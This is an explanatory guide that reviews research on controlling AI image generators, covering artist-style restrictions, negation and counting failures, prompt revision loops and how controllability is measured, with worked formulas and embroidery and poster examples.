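The exception for studios mattered because people were turning their photos into scenes like those of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The studio's look is largely that of its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive, so prompts that name him fall under the refusal, but users can ask for much the same picture by naming the studio. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that Ghibli requests sometimes worked and sometimes brought up a copyright warning, and suggests the warnings came from the language model's own behavior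 and not from a deliberate rule. In Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025), the reporter found that most refusals came only after ChatGPT had drawn much of the image.

The current policy is less certain. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, which describe OpenAI's safety checks, don't mention artists' styles. The Pokémon cat from April 2026 suggests that OpenAI still allows the styles of studios and games. The March 2025 refusal is the clearest public statement on living artists' styles, and it is safest to assume it still holds.

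By late July 2026, ChatGPT had started declining to imitate named authors, living or dead, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). *Copyright win, sorry, ChatGPT won't help you write like Hemingway anymore* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the same change. ChatGPT told one tester that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright, and The Next Web concluded that copyright now determined which authors it would imitate. That doesn't explain why it also avoided imitating Charles Dickens, who died in 1870. If the language model that writes image prompts adopts the same restriction, requests that name dead painters could start to fail too, though no one seems to have reported this yet.

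US copyright protects particular works, not styles, as The Next Web notes, but an imitation that comes too close to an original can infringe. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from using artists' names, creative works or phrases such as "in the style of" in their prompts. A designer who hopes to sell pictures through Adobe should describe a style's visible features from the start, because removing an artist's name later means rewriting the prompt and probably getting a different look.

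## Holding the image to constraints

A drawing can be slightly off in style and still work on a worksheet, but it either meets or fails a constraint such as a plain background or a leaf with exactly seven lobes. Constraints matter most when a machine will process the picture, because a machine can't overlook a stray mark the way a reader can.

### Pictures for an embroidery machine

An embroidery machine needs a stitch file, which software makes from a vector drawing. Vector drawings store shapes as outlines called paths. Too much small detail or too many jagged lines can make the stitching fail. *Case Study of GAI for Generating Novel Images for Real-World Embroidery* (Glazko, Arugunta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Washington tried to generate images without these problems.

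The work began in fall 2023 with one researcher, whose cognitive and motor disabilities make it hard to draw designs by hand or on a screen. The researcher asked DALL-E 2 for pictures and turned them into stitch files. Some had too many tiny details, and others were off-center or cut off at the edge. The researcher had to keep specifying line width, complexity and position in the prompt, which was slow and repetitive.

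In early 2024, four colleagues tried saving these requirements in custom GPTs, with DALL-E 3 now generating the images. Over two months, each built a GPT for one subject: lotus flowers, Monstera leaves, mountain scenery or paisleys (curled teardrop shapes, often filled with small ornaments). They revised the instructions, uploaded example files and reviewed their notes every week. The first researcher then used the GPTs as an ordinary customer would, without prompt engineering, and tested the designs for stitching.

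This researcher got far fewer off-center pictures than before and fewer with too many paths, and needed less back-and-forth to get a usable one. The lotus stitched well, and the researcher called it "beautiful". A Monstera leaf also converted cleanly into a stitch file. The final instructions asked for a simple, centered silhouette on white with few holes. They banned small details and anything that looked like embroidery, because DALL-E 3 sometimes drew the texture of stitches into the picture, and the conversion software turned that texture into an overly complex drawing.

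The mountain GPT once produced a scene that its builder liked very much, but it drew the scene inside an embroidery hoop. The unwanted background had more than 500 paths, too many to stitch.

The paisleys were the hardest to correct. They kept coming out full of dots, even after the builder rewrote the instructions to exclude dots and uploaded sample paisleys without any. Sometimes the GPT identified the dots in its picture, apologized and tried again, usually with no fewer dots. DALL-E 3 drew from text, so the samples could help only if the language model described them in words. A description of a dot-free paisley might not mention dots at all, or it would have to include a phrase like "no dots".

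The study is weak evidence that the configurations caused the improvement. The researcher counted paths for the new designs, but the team published no success rates and left a quantitative evaluation for later. The study also had no control group, such as the same requests sent to DALL-E 3 without the saved instructions. The image model changed along with the configuration, and the subjects changed from a dolphin and a duck to lotuses and leaves. When Jahani and colleagues ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 unchanged on DALL-E 3, the pictures improved, so the new model may explain some of the improvement here too.

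The paisley failure is easier to interpret. Saved instructions and examples did not reliably keep dots out of DALL-E 3's pictures.

### Why "no dots" can produce dots

People write captions about what a picture shows. Someone who posts a photo of a desk seldom mentions that it has no lamp, so when "lamp" appears in a training caption, the picture usually contains one. A model can therefore learn to link the word to the object very well but see few examples of how "no" changes the meaning.

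Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *NegT2IBench* using matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". They generated 211,200 images with eleven open-weight models, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Software checked that the cup was there, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out, and then checked its color. The software agreed with human labelers about as well as they agreed with each other.

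Nine of the eleven models did worse with one exclusion than with one ordinary requirement. The drop was largest for color, where the average success rate fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent. A model that ignored the color words would probably have done much better than 31 percent, since most cups aren't red. Mentioning red therefore seems to have made red cups more likely. A prompt for just "a cup" would have tested this directly, but the researchers left that control for future work. Models did almost as well with exclusions about distance, such as "not far from", as with the positive versions (43.2 against 45.8 percent).

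People see the same problem. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (November 2026), Gautam, Bharati and colleagues showed annotators pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image without revealing the prompts. What the prompt had ruled out was still visible in 87.3 percent of the pictures. The annotators often disagreed about individual pictures, so the exact figure is uncertain.

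The same study included one OpenAI model, the now withdrawn GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers used software to rate how strongly an object appeared when a prompt asked for it and when a prompt excluded it. Their score is the difference between the two ratings, so 1 would mean the exclusion always worked. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open-weight models averaged 0.027. The software probably missed some successes, but both scores are far below 1.

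With FLUX.2, prompts that replaced a word with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", scored about twice as high as prompts with "no" or "not" (0.058 against 0.027). Both scores are low, but the comparison supports describing what should be in the image rather than what should be left out. "A bare desk" is probably safer than "a desk without a lamp", and "solid teardrop shapes" is probably safer than "paisleys with no dots".

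### How a negative prompt works

The negative prompt, the separate box for unwanted things in many diffusion tools, works by changing the guidance formula. The program still uses *e*₁, the noise predicted with the prompt, but replaces *e*₀, the noise predicted without it, with *e*₋, a prediction for the unwanted thing:

*e* = *e*₋ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₋)

For the pixel in the earlier example, *e*₀ was 0.30, *e*₁ was 0.34 and the guidance weight *w* was 7.5, so ordinary guidance gave 0.60. If the prediction for "dots" is 0.38, the formula gives 0.38 + 7.5 × (0.34 − 0.38) = 0.08. The pixel moves in the opposite direction because guidance now pushes the picture away from dots. If the prediction for "dots" is also 0.34, the difference is zero and the formula returns 0.34, the plain prediction with the prompt.

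The user types "dots" rather than "no dots", so the model doesn't have to interpret "no" as it would in an ordinary prompt. But steering away from "dots" may also remove other small round things that belong in the picture, such as a frog's eyes. The method also doesn't work on some fast models, which run without guidance and so have no second prediction to replace.

OpenAI lists no negative prompt among the settings for GPT-Image-2.6 and tells users to state exclusions in the prompt itself. The teacher's worksheet GPT therefore has to put "no shading" in the prompt. Its language model could rewrite that as a positive description, such as "flat white inside the outline", before sending the prompt to the image model.

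### Why numbers go wrong

In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (2025), Testolin, Hou and Zorzi asked five image models for between one and ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. Software counted the objects in each picture. FLUX gave the right number 44 percent of the time, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 41 percent, DALL-E 2 34 percent, DALL-E 3 32 percent and Stable Diffusion 2.1 28 percent.

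The researchers also applied a test from child psychology. A child "knows" three if they give three objects at least 67 percent of the time when asked for three, and less than half the time when asked for another number. Stable Diffusion 3.5 met this standard for numbers up to three, FLUX and DALL-E 2 up to two, and DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 only for one. When asked for dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 occasionally arranged them in the shape of the numeral.

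DALL-E 3 tended to draw too many people and butterflies. The researchers used it through the API, where a language model rewrote their prompts, and details added in the rewriting may have caused some of the extra figures.

Captions may also be part of the reason image generators count poorly. Testolin and colleagues examined two large collections of captioned pictures and found that large numbers were much rarer than small ones. In a small sample they checked by hand, some captions gave a number that didn't match the picture.

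Crowding is another possible cause. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects, and the model places each of *n* objects at random. Two that land in the same place merge into one. According to Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, the expected number of missing objects is then about

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*M*

If an image has room for 100 lotus flowers, a request for ten produces about half a flower too few on average, and a request for twenty produces nearly two too few. Doubling the request roughly quadruples the shortfall. The formula explains only missing objects, not DALL-E 3's extra butterflies.

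If crowding matters, asking for an orderly arrangement should help. Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems, including DALL-E 3 in early 2025, and scored each picture from 0 to 1 by how close its count came to the request. Prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.32 for a random arrangement and 0.31 for a natural scene. The researchers didn't report an average for prompts that specified no arrangement. Every system did badly above 50 objects.

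In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (November 2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for different numbers of the same object, starting from the same noise each time. From two to eight, a larger number usually produced more objects. From 12 to 30, the layout stayed much the same when the number changed, and the count went up or down about as much as it would with a new seed. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image loosely followed the number up to 25, but for requests from 12 to 30 they produced the exact number in only 13 and 21 percent of pictures, respectively.

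The researchers then supplied the number as a layout instead. They added noise to a grid with the right number of objects and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium start from there. People counted the requested number of objects in 59 percent of these pictures, compared with 4 percent when the number was only in the prompt. If each attempt is independent, getting one correct picture would take about 25 attempts on average with the prompt alone and fewer than two with the grid.

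ChatGPT users can't change the starting noise. They could upload a rough sketch with a circle where each of the twelve flowers should go, but the study didn't test that, and an image model may treat a sketch more loosely.

### Scenes that go against habit

A request can also fail because the model has nearly always seen its parts together with something else. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025, published at CVPR 2026) gives the example of a wolf and a bat at midday. The image model drew a moonlit night because it associated wolves and bats with night, and this influenced the early denoising steps, which settle the layout and overall colors. The later steps, which form the details, came too late to change the lighting.

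The paper's remedy is to start with an easier prompt and switch partway through. For "a dragon blowing water", the model spends the first few steps on a dragon blowing white smoke, which has a similar shape. It then switches to the real prompt, and the smoke becomes water. A language model chooses the substitute prompt and when to switch. On 100 difficult prompts, this raised FLUX's score for matching the prompt from 44 to 62 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o. On simple prompts without a contradiction, the score hardly changed (from 93.5 to 93.1).

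The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* sorts the remaining failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The language model chose a poor substitute | 63.3% | A man welding without a mask |
| The image model couldn't draw the scene | 33.3% | A man jumping into an empty swimming pool |
| The switch came at the wrong step | 3.3% | – |

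These shares match 19, 10 and 1 out of 30 cases, so the sample may have been small. In many of the cases with a poor substitute, such as the welder, choosing a better one by hand fixed the picture. The empty pool didn't improve even with a suitable substitute.

Two of these examples, a welder without a mask and a pool without water, leave out something the scene usually includes. A paisley without dots may be similar if most paisleys in the training pictures had dots. The method needs access to the denoising steps, so it works for open-weight models but not in ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user might get some of the benefit by asking for an ordinary scene first and then changing the one detail that should be unusual.

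### Strict requests and open ones

Besides drawing things the user excluded, an image generator can also add things nobody mentioned, like the embroidery hoop. A model can't simply learn to draw nothing extra, because many users like the extras.

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, described a training method that treats the two kinds of request differently. A language model sorted 10,000 real user prompts by how much freedom they left:

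| Label | Prompts | Example | Checks for unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,140 | A pixel-art trader spaceship from above with no background | Each stated exclusion, the background, any named style, and anything prominent that the user didn't request |
| Neutral | 4,443 | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market | Only constraints that the prompt states |
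| Open | 2,405 | "cat in red moccasins" | None |

During training, the image model made 24 pictures for each prompt, and the method pushed it toward the ones with higher scores. The score combined how much people would probably like the picture, whether it contained what the prompt asked for, and whether it passed the checks for unwanted content. Those checks counted only for strict prompts, so a neutral prompt with one clear exclusion got a checklist, but failing it didn't lower the score.

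To see whether the sorting helped, Ban and colleagues trained another version of FLUX.2-dev that applied the checks to every prompt. It removed unwanted decorations, but it could also flatten a harmless background into plain white. An AI judge preferred the version trained with sorting to the original FLUX.2-dev in 64.2 percent of comparisons, against 60.5 percent for the version trained without it. With a second AI judge, the rates were almost the same (56.2 and 55.6 percent). The gap was larger when the researchers used another model to predict what people would like.

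These figures measure which picture the judge liked better overall, not how often the trained model obeyed a strict prompt. Two of the researchers also labeled 400 prompts as strict or not, and the language model agreed with them 89.5 percent of the time. It missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, and a person whose request is missed this way could still get the hoop.

It is unclear whether OpenAI trains its models similarly. Ending a strict request with "show only the leaf and nothing else" at least makes it clear to both the language model and the image model that the request is strict.

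### Asking in words and enforcing by other means

The wording of a prompt affects how likely an image is to meet a constraint. A setting or a separate program can sometimes guarantee that it does, though usually for only part of what the user wants.

| Constraint | In words | By other means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dimensions | "A wide picture" | The size setting | The subject is too small or off-center |
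| Empty background | "Plain white background" | The transparent background setting | The model draws a shadow or a hoop as part of the subject |
| Editable outlines | "Vector style" | SVG output | The file has hundreds of paths |
| Only one area changes | "Change only the vase" | A mask, then pasting the edit into the original | A seam shows at the edge |
| Exact number or lettering | "Twelve flowers" | Code that places the copies or the text | The result looks mechanical |

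GPT-Image-2.6 accepts custom dimensions if both are multiples of 16 and neither side is more than three times the other. A developer can therefore request a 1536-by-864 slide, but setting the size doesn't reserve room for a title. The developer can also request an SVG file with a transparent background, so the fabric or page shows through around the drawing. SVG output always has editable paths, but it can have too many, as the mountain scene did.

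A mask marks the area of a picture that an edit should change, and a developer can send one instead of an overlay with a circle. The developer can then use the same mask to paste only the masked area of the edited picture back into the original.

Some pictures are best drawn by a program. Villari and Labate (2026) first illustrated their medical review, *PCSK9 in the Immunometabolism of Type 2 Diabetes*, with OpenAI's image generator. When they revised it, they rebuilt both illustrations with Python code, written with AI assistance, that draws simple geometric shapes and puts each label at a set position. They don't say why they switched. They had not kept the original prompts, but they could publish the code, which anyone can rerun to get the same figures with the labels spelled the same way.

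Drawing with code works better for diagrams than for plants and animals. In 2023, Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write SVG drawings directly, and the best dolphin they got was unrecognizable. Newer language models probably do better, but a flowchart is still much easier to describe in coordinates than a dolphin.

### The embroidery request, reworked

The final Monstera instructions from the embroidery study can show how these methods fit together.

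| In the original instructions | Possible problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A silhouette, but "only the outline" | A silhouette is a filled shape and an outline is a line | "One solid shape" |
| Few holes and slits | The number is left open | "Three wide slits on each side" |
| No appearance of embroidery | The words name the unwanted thing | Leave out any mention of embroidery |
| A white background | The model may add to it | The transparent background setting |
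| No small details | "Small" could mean anything | A script that finds shapes below a set size |

The new prompt borrows some wording from OpenAI's example of a bakery logo, which also has to be simple and easy to reproduce:

> Draw a single Monstera leaf, seen flat from above, as one solid dark green shape with a smooth edge. Three wide slits run inward on each side, and the surface between them is unbroken. The leaf is centered and fills most of the square. Use flat color, clean vector-like shapes, and a strong silhouette. Show only the leaf.

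A developer would send this to GPT-Image-2.6 and request a square SVG with a transparent background. A script would then count the paths and reject any file with more than, say, 20. It could also flag shapes too small to stitch, such as those under 2 millimeters across. If the finished design is 100 millimeters wide and the drawing is 1,024 units wide, that limit is about 20 units.

The same script could remove the paisley dots. In an SVG, each dot is often a separate small shape that the script can delete without regenerating the image. Dots that are holes cut into a larger shape would need a different fix, such as filling them in. For a border of twelve lotuses, the image model would draw one flower and the script would place twelve copies, so the count would always be right.

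Someone working in ChatGPT can save the wording in a configuration but not the API settings. A skill, a reusable workflow that OpenAI's plugins can contain, could also include the script. Either way, they should still look at the picture before stitching it, because a neatly drawn hoop might add only two large paths and pass every automatic check.

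## Revising prompts and the gap between intention and result

Some faults in a generated image are easy to name, such as an unwanted embroidery hoop around a mountain scene. More often, a person can see that a picture isn't what they wanted but can't say why. They may not have decided exactly what they want, or they may lack the words to describe it. The prompt may also be clear, but the image model doesn't follow all of it.

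Each shows up differently when the biology teacher revises the frog poster.

| Source of the gap | What happens with the poster | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| No settled picture | The teacher rejects a watercolor, then a photograph, then asks for a watercolor again | Comparing several ideas before refining one |
| No words for it | The teacher dislikes the frog but can only write "make it livelier" | Choosing between pictures or uploading a reference image |
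| The model misses | The prompt says the front feet grip the stem, but they float beside it | Trying again, rewording or editing |

To tell these apart, the teacher can make four pictures from the same prompt. If the feet float in all four, the model probably can't draw them properly from that wording. If they float in two, another try may be enough. If all four pictures match the prompt and the teacher likes none of them, the problem is the prompt or the idea behind it.

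### One revision cycle

For the floating feet, a careful revision has four steps:

1. Inspect the picture against the prompt, one phrase at a time. Is the whole frog visible? Is it in the left third? Is the right side empty?
2. Name the fault as something visible. "The front feet don't touch the reed" is more useful than "the pose is off".
3. Change one thing. The teacher replaces "its front feet gripping the stem" with "the toes of both front feet wrapped around the reed" and leaves the rest alone.
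4. Compare the new picture with the old one, checking the feet and everything that was already right. Keep the better picture and its prompt.

If the teacher also changes the light in step 3, they can't tell which change improved the picture. Even with a single change, one new picture is weak evidence. If the old wording produced gripping feet half the time, a new wording that made no difference would give four good pictures in a row only about 6 percent of the time.

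In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to revise prompts automatically. For comparison, they also redrew the faulty pictures from unchanged prompts. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of requirements met rose from 72.1 percent to 73.8 percent with redrawing alone and to 77.0 percent with revised prompts, so about a third of the apparent benefit of revision came from drawing again.

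### How edits undo earlier gains

Suppose a picture has *n* requirements right. A revision repairs one fault with probability *q*, but it also spoils each correct feature with probability *b*. The expected change in the number of correct features is

*q* − *nb*

With *q* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, a picture with two correct features gains an average of 0.4 correct features per revision. At six correct features the expected gain is zero, so a request with ten requirements tends to stall around six, however many revisions the person makes. The person can avoid this by going back to the best version whenever a revision makes the picture worse, provided they notice the damage.

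In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025), 24 people made posters with ChatGPT and with an experimental system called HAICo. In interviews, ten said ChatGPT's revisions were unpredictable. Four said it changed things they wanted to keep, five said it ignored specific instructions, and four had to describe the whole picture again. One participant resorted to writing "do not change the previous elements, only add". These interview answers don't show how often revisions went wrong. ChatGPT used gpt-image-1 at first and gpt-image-1.5 later.

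The features most likely to disappear when the model draws a new picture are probably those the prompt didn't mention, because they appeared by chance. If the teacher likes an unrequested dewdrop on the reed, the next prompt should mention it.

### Does skill close the gap?

If prompting is hard because people struggle to find the right words, those trained to talk about pictures should do better at it. Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Creativity*, tested this with 25 students from a design college and a technical university. They used an 11-question survey to score each student on visual literacy (experience with drawing and composition), AI literacy (knowledge and use of AI) and prompting literacy (experience with image generators).

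The students had 30 minutes to design a "Brutalist medieval castle in disarray" in Midjourney, a task that a commercial studio gives to job applicants. Three of the studio's artists, who didn't know who had made each picture, rated it from 1 to 5 for visual appeal and for how well it fulfilled the brief. The students rated how close their picture came to what they had imagined.

Visual literacy predicted how well a picture fulfilled the brief (p = .009), but not how appealing it was or how closely it matched what the student had imagined. AI literacy and prompting literacy predicted none of the three ratings. The evidence for the one positive result is weak because the researchers tested nine combinations of literacy and rating, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p value below about .006.

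They suggest that appeal didn't depend on skill because image generators make attractive pictures for everyone. But the artists rated the pictures only 2.45 on average for appeal, lower than the 2.94 for fulfilling the brief. Half an hour with Midjourney may not have been enough for anyone's skill to show.

*The Unseen Hand* (Canossa, Toender and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the same students' prompts, found that more visually literate students used more adjectives (a correlation of 0.61) and a wider vocabulary, and named more media and art movements. It found no clear evidence that they wrote more about composition or light, which a brief about a building might need.

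A closer look at six of the students suggests that the gap between intention and result arose differently at the two schools. Design students usually began with a clear idea, struggled to turn it into a prompt, and grew frustrated when Midjourney couldn't match it. Some wanted to start from a sketch. Technical students kept close to the wording of the brief and relied more on Midjourney for ideas. Many students' prompting improved during the session, which may be why earlier experience made little difference.

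In *Using customized GPT to develop prompting proficiency in architectural AI-generated images*, Salazar Rodriguez, Joyce and Julfendi (2025) tried to teach the vocabulary directly. They divided 36 architecture students in Singapore into three groups of 12. The first group had a prompting guide and Archiprompt, a custom GPT that played experts such as a sustainability consultant, who might suggest "green roofs". The second had the guide without the experts, and the third had no help.

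The students looked at a picture and guessed the prompt behind it, such as "A tropical villa rendered in watercolor located on a coastal cliff". DALL-E then drew a picture from each student's version. The similarity score, out of 100, compared the student's prompt with the hidden one:

- Students with the guide and the experts scored about 12 points higher than those with no help and wrote about 9 more words per prompt.
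- Students with only the guide scored about 7 points higher than those with no help.
- The experts' extra 5 points over the guide alone were not statistically significant.

The abstract also reports that prompts became more concrete, but the researchers' test found no significant difference (p = .161). The small differences favored the students who received no help.

The study scored the students' prompts, not the pictures DALL-E drew from them. The hidden prompts followed the pattern that the guide taught, so the guided students had in effect learned the format of the answers. A student who wrote "timber house on a hillside, loose watercolor" might have got an equally good picture with a lower score. The analysis also treated four answers from each student as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The study shows that a custom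 GPT and a guide can teach people to write a certain kind of prompt, but it is still unknown whether those prompts brought the pictures closer to what the students wanted.

### Choosing between pictures

People can often recognize what they want more easily than they can describe it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation*, software by another research group, therefore asks questions and offers pictures as the answers. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" sees pictures of mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, and clicks one. The software adds the choice to a list, asks about another feature, and finally writes a prompt from the list. All the pictures for one question share the same seed and differ only in the wording for that feature, so the visible differences come mostly from that feature.

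Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, give a rule for which question to ask next. A language model estimates how likely the user is to choose each option, and the software scores the question as

α · H, where H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability of option *i*, α is how much the feature matters to the picture, and H is the uncertainty about the answer. If four styles seem equally likely, H is 2. If a plain background is 90 percent likely and the only alternative 10 percent, H is 0.47. The software would ask about style unless the background mattered more than about four times as much.

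To test the software, the researchers recruited 128 people through Prolific and gave each one of eight tasks, such as designing a logo or a room. Half typed and revised their own prompts, and half answered picture questions. Both groups used FLUX.1 for up to 15 minutes, then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Typing prompts | Answering picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to get the result they wanted | 4.45 | 5.48 |
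| Being able to tell the system what they wanted | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Being clear about the goal and able to judge the result | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Overall support for what they envisioned | 4.81 | 5.59 |

The totals were 19.8 percent higher with the questions, and people asked for fewer pictures before they were satisfied (4.9 against 8.1). They reported about the same workload. When typing prompts, frequent users of image generators gave somewhat higher ratings than occasional users (19.7 against 17.6 out of 28), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. With the questions, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, so the questions may make up for a lack of prompting experience.

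The saving in pictures is smaller than it looks because the count leaves out the pictures inside the questions. People answered about 10.6 questions each, with several pictures per question. They also rated their own results, with no outside judge, and someone who has just made ten choices may feel closer to the picture for that reason alone.

Some questions also helped people work out what they wanted. One participant said that the question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". Another started with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended, six pictures later, with a 160-word prompt. The questions did not fix the image model's own faults, and a few people still got wrong colors or saw a revision spoil something that had been right.

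### Settling on a picture too early

Seeing a finished picture can also lead a person to settle on one idea before thinking of others. Psychologists who study design call this fixation. If someone asks ChatGPT for a poster about spending less time on phones, it will usually draw one at once, and the person then adjusts that poster instead of considering a different one. The HAICo study gives the example of a person who wants a street scene to feel "more lively". If the model changes the time of day and the result seems roughly right, the person may accept it and never consider adding people to the street.

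HAICo starts with a grid of ideas, each with a title, a thumbnail and a short description. Its language model draws them from distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet jokes. For the phone poster, one idea was the interrupting cow from the knock-knock joke. The person picks an idea to draw, then refines the picture with menus. When asked to make the students in the background do something more fun, for example, HAICo offered a choice of roles for the cow, including "a playful coach" and "a tour guide".

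Each of the 24 participants made posters on one theme with HAICo and on another with ChatGPT, and could submit as many as they thought were ready to print. With HAICo they tried more ideas (2.9 against 2.0) and wrote fewer revision prompts per idea (1.6 against 2.9). Five raters found the HAICo posters more original (3.2 against 2.4 out of 5) and about as useful.

This supports the fixation argument but doesn't prove it. HAICo and ChatGPT differ in their ideas, layout and menus as well as in when they show a finished picture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing a picture early. The originality may have come mainly from HAICo's language model, which supplied many of the ideas. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, though they didn't know which system had made each poster.

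Exploring first also takes time that some people don't need to spend. Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear picture in mind. A teacher drawing one particular oak leaf can skip this step, but for the poster they could ask for five one-sentence ideas, choose one, and then request a picture. A builder can save this process as an instruction, and one participant planned to make a custom GPT for it.

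### Software that runs the cycle

Software can inspect pictures and revise prompts without a person. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, built a loop around Google's Imagen 3 that works like this:

1. A language model turns the user's prompt into yes-or-no questions. It also writes a fuller first prompt.
2. The image model draws a picture, and a model that can read pictures answers the questions.
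3. For each "no", the model explains what went wrong and suggests new wording. A separate request asks it to improve the best picture so far as a whole.
4. A language model checks the new prompts against the questions and restores any requirement that the revision dropped.
5. The image model draws from the new prompts. A judge model compares the results with the best picture so far in six votes, reversing the order of the two pictures for half of them, and keeps the winner.
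6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the system has made eight pictures. It can also stop earlier if the best picture hasn't changed for a set number of rounds.

One user prompt asked for a close-up of an antique book with "knowledge is power" on the cover in thick, flowing gold calligraphy. The prompt yielded ten questions for checking the picture, including whether the lettering appeared to have thick brushstrokes. The first picture failed that check because the lettering was thin and elegant. The revised prompt asked for "visible brushstrokes, ridges, and uneven texture", and the next picture followed it.

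A loop can also introduce faults. The first rewrite placed the book in front of a dark oak bookshelf, although one of the system's own questions was whether the background was uncluttered. Revisions can also drift from the request over several rounds. Given a fantastical prompt, the language model sometimes treated the scene as illogical and "fixed" it, which is why the system needs step 4.

VisualPrompter is simpler. It breaks the prompt into small facts and checks each one in the first picture. If nothing is missing, it stops. Otherwise it writes a new prompt with more detail about the missing facts and generates another picture. For "An old man riding a unicycle", the new prompt had the man balancing on a single upright wheel. A final step adds words to make the picture more attractive, in this case including "outdoors" and "elegant", which were not in the original prompt.

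Both systems produced better results than a single attempt. VisualPrompter raised the average share of requirements met from 78.4 to 83.0 percent across four image models and two benchmarks. The table shows the equivalent scores for Maestro on two sets of prompts, including only those that Imagen 3 had not fully satisfied in eight tries.

| Method | Harder PartiPrompts | DSG-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82.6 | 77.2 |
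| One rewrite, without looking at a picture | 85.5 | 81.5 |
| Maestro | 92.1 | 88.2 |

A single rewrite gave about a third of the gain, and the loop added the rest. Some of that probably came from having more tries, as it did with VisualPrompter. Wan and colleagues also found that keeping the best picture so far worked better than always revising the latest one, as the *q* − *nb* formula would predict.

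### When the judge misses the fault

A loop can only correct the faults its judge sees. Suppose 30 percent of an image model's pictures meet a request. The judge accepts all of these but also accepts 20 percent of the faulty ones, and the loop keeps drawing until the judge accepts something. The share of accepted pictures that are faulty is then

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 32 percent

That is much better than the 70 percent without a loop. But if only 5 percent of pictures meet a hard request, the share of accepted pictures that are faulty rises to 79 percent. A loop therefore helps least with hard requests, where it is most needed. Detecting a fault may not be enough to fix it either. The paisley GPT's replies acknowledged the dots and apologized for them, but it usually drew them again.

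The judge can also find faults that aren't there. VisualPrompter counts every fact that depends on a missing object as missing too. In one example with seven facts about a dog in the grass, if the judge overlooked the dog, five of them would count as missing, and the software would revise parts of the prompt that had worked.

The published scores can also miss errors like these. Wu and colleagues used the model Qwen2-VL both to guide VisualPrompter and to score its pictures, so a fault that Qwen2-VL can't detect would neither trigger a revision nor lower the score. They also asked ten people to compare pictures, and those people generally preferred the ones from revised prompts. Maestro's loop used Gemini 1.5, and its final scoring used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model from the same family that may miss some of the same errors. Three of the researchers' colleagues compared Maestro's pictures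 with those of another automatic method, and their preferences roughly matched the model's.

Questions written from the prompt also do little to reveal unwanted extras. "Is the background plain?" could catch the embroidery hoop, but "Is there a mountain?" would not. A loop of this kind can't detect that the teacher imagined a different frog, because it checks the picture against the words. Someone who runs the cycle by hand can ask better questions, such as "Is there anything here besides the leaf?" and "Is this the leaf on my desk?"

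## Measuring how controllable image models are

Researchers measure how controllable an image model is by asking yes-or-no questions about hundreds or thousands of its pictures and counting how often the answer is yes.

### From a prompt to a score

The prompt "three green frogs to the left of a red mushroom" has six requirements: the frogs, their number, their color, the mushroom, its color and the position. Researchers write a question for each one. An early collection of such questions, *TIFA* (2023), has 25,000 for about 4,000 prompts.

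The questions used to check an image need careful wording. To check a count, the software in *Keystone* (2026) asks two questions, such as whether there are exactly three frogs and whether there are four or more, and the second answer has to be no. To check for a red mushroom, it takes the lower of two probabilities, that there is a mushroom and that it is red, so a picture without a mushroom gets no credit for color.

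The answers can come from a detector, a vision-language model or people. A detector finds certain kinds of object in an image and marks where they are. GenEval, a widely quoted test from 2023, relies on one. A vision-language model accepts an image and a question in ordinary words, so it can also judge things that a detector has no category for. People are slow and expensive, but researchers judge the other two methods by how well they agree with people.

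In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated ten DALL-E 3 pictures for each prompt and asked participants to select the ones that matched. To keep prompt rewriting from affecting the results, they tried again until the prompt DALL-E 3 used was identical to their own. For simple relations such as "on", "in" and "near", an average of more than 80 percent of participants accepted a picture, compared with under 40 percent for DALL-E 2 in an earlier study. DALL-E 3 did worse when the prompt reversed the usual roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger", or included two relations at once.

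### One requirement or all of them

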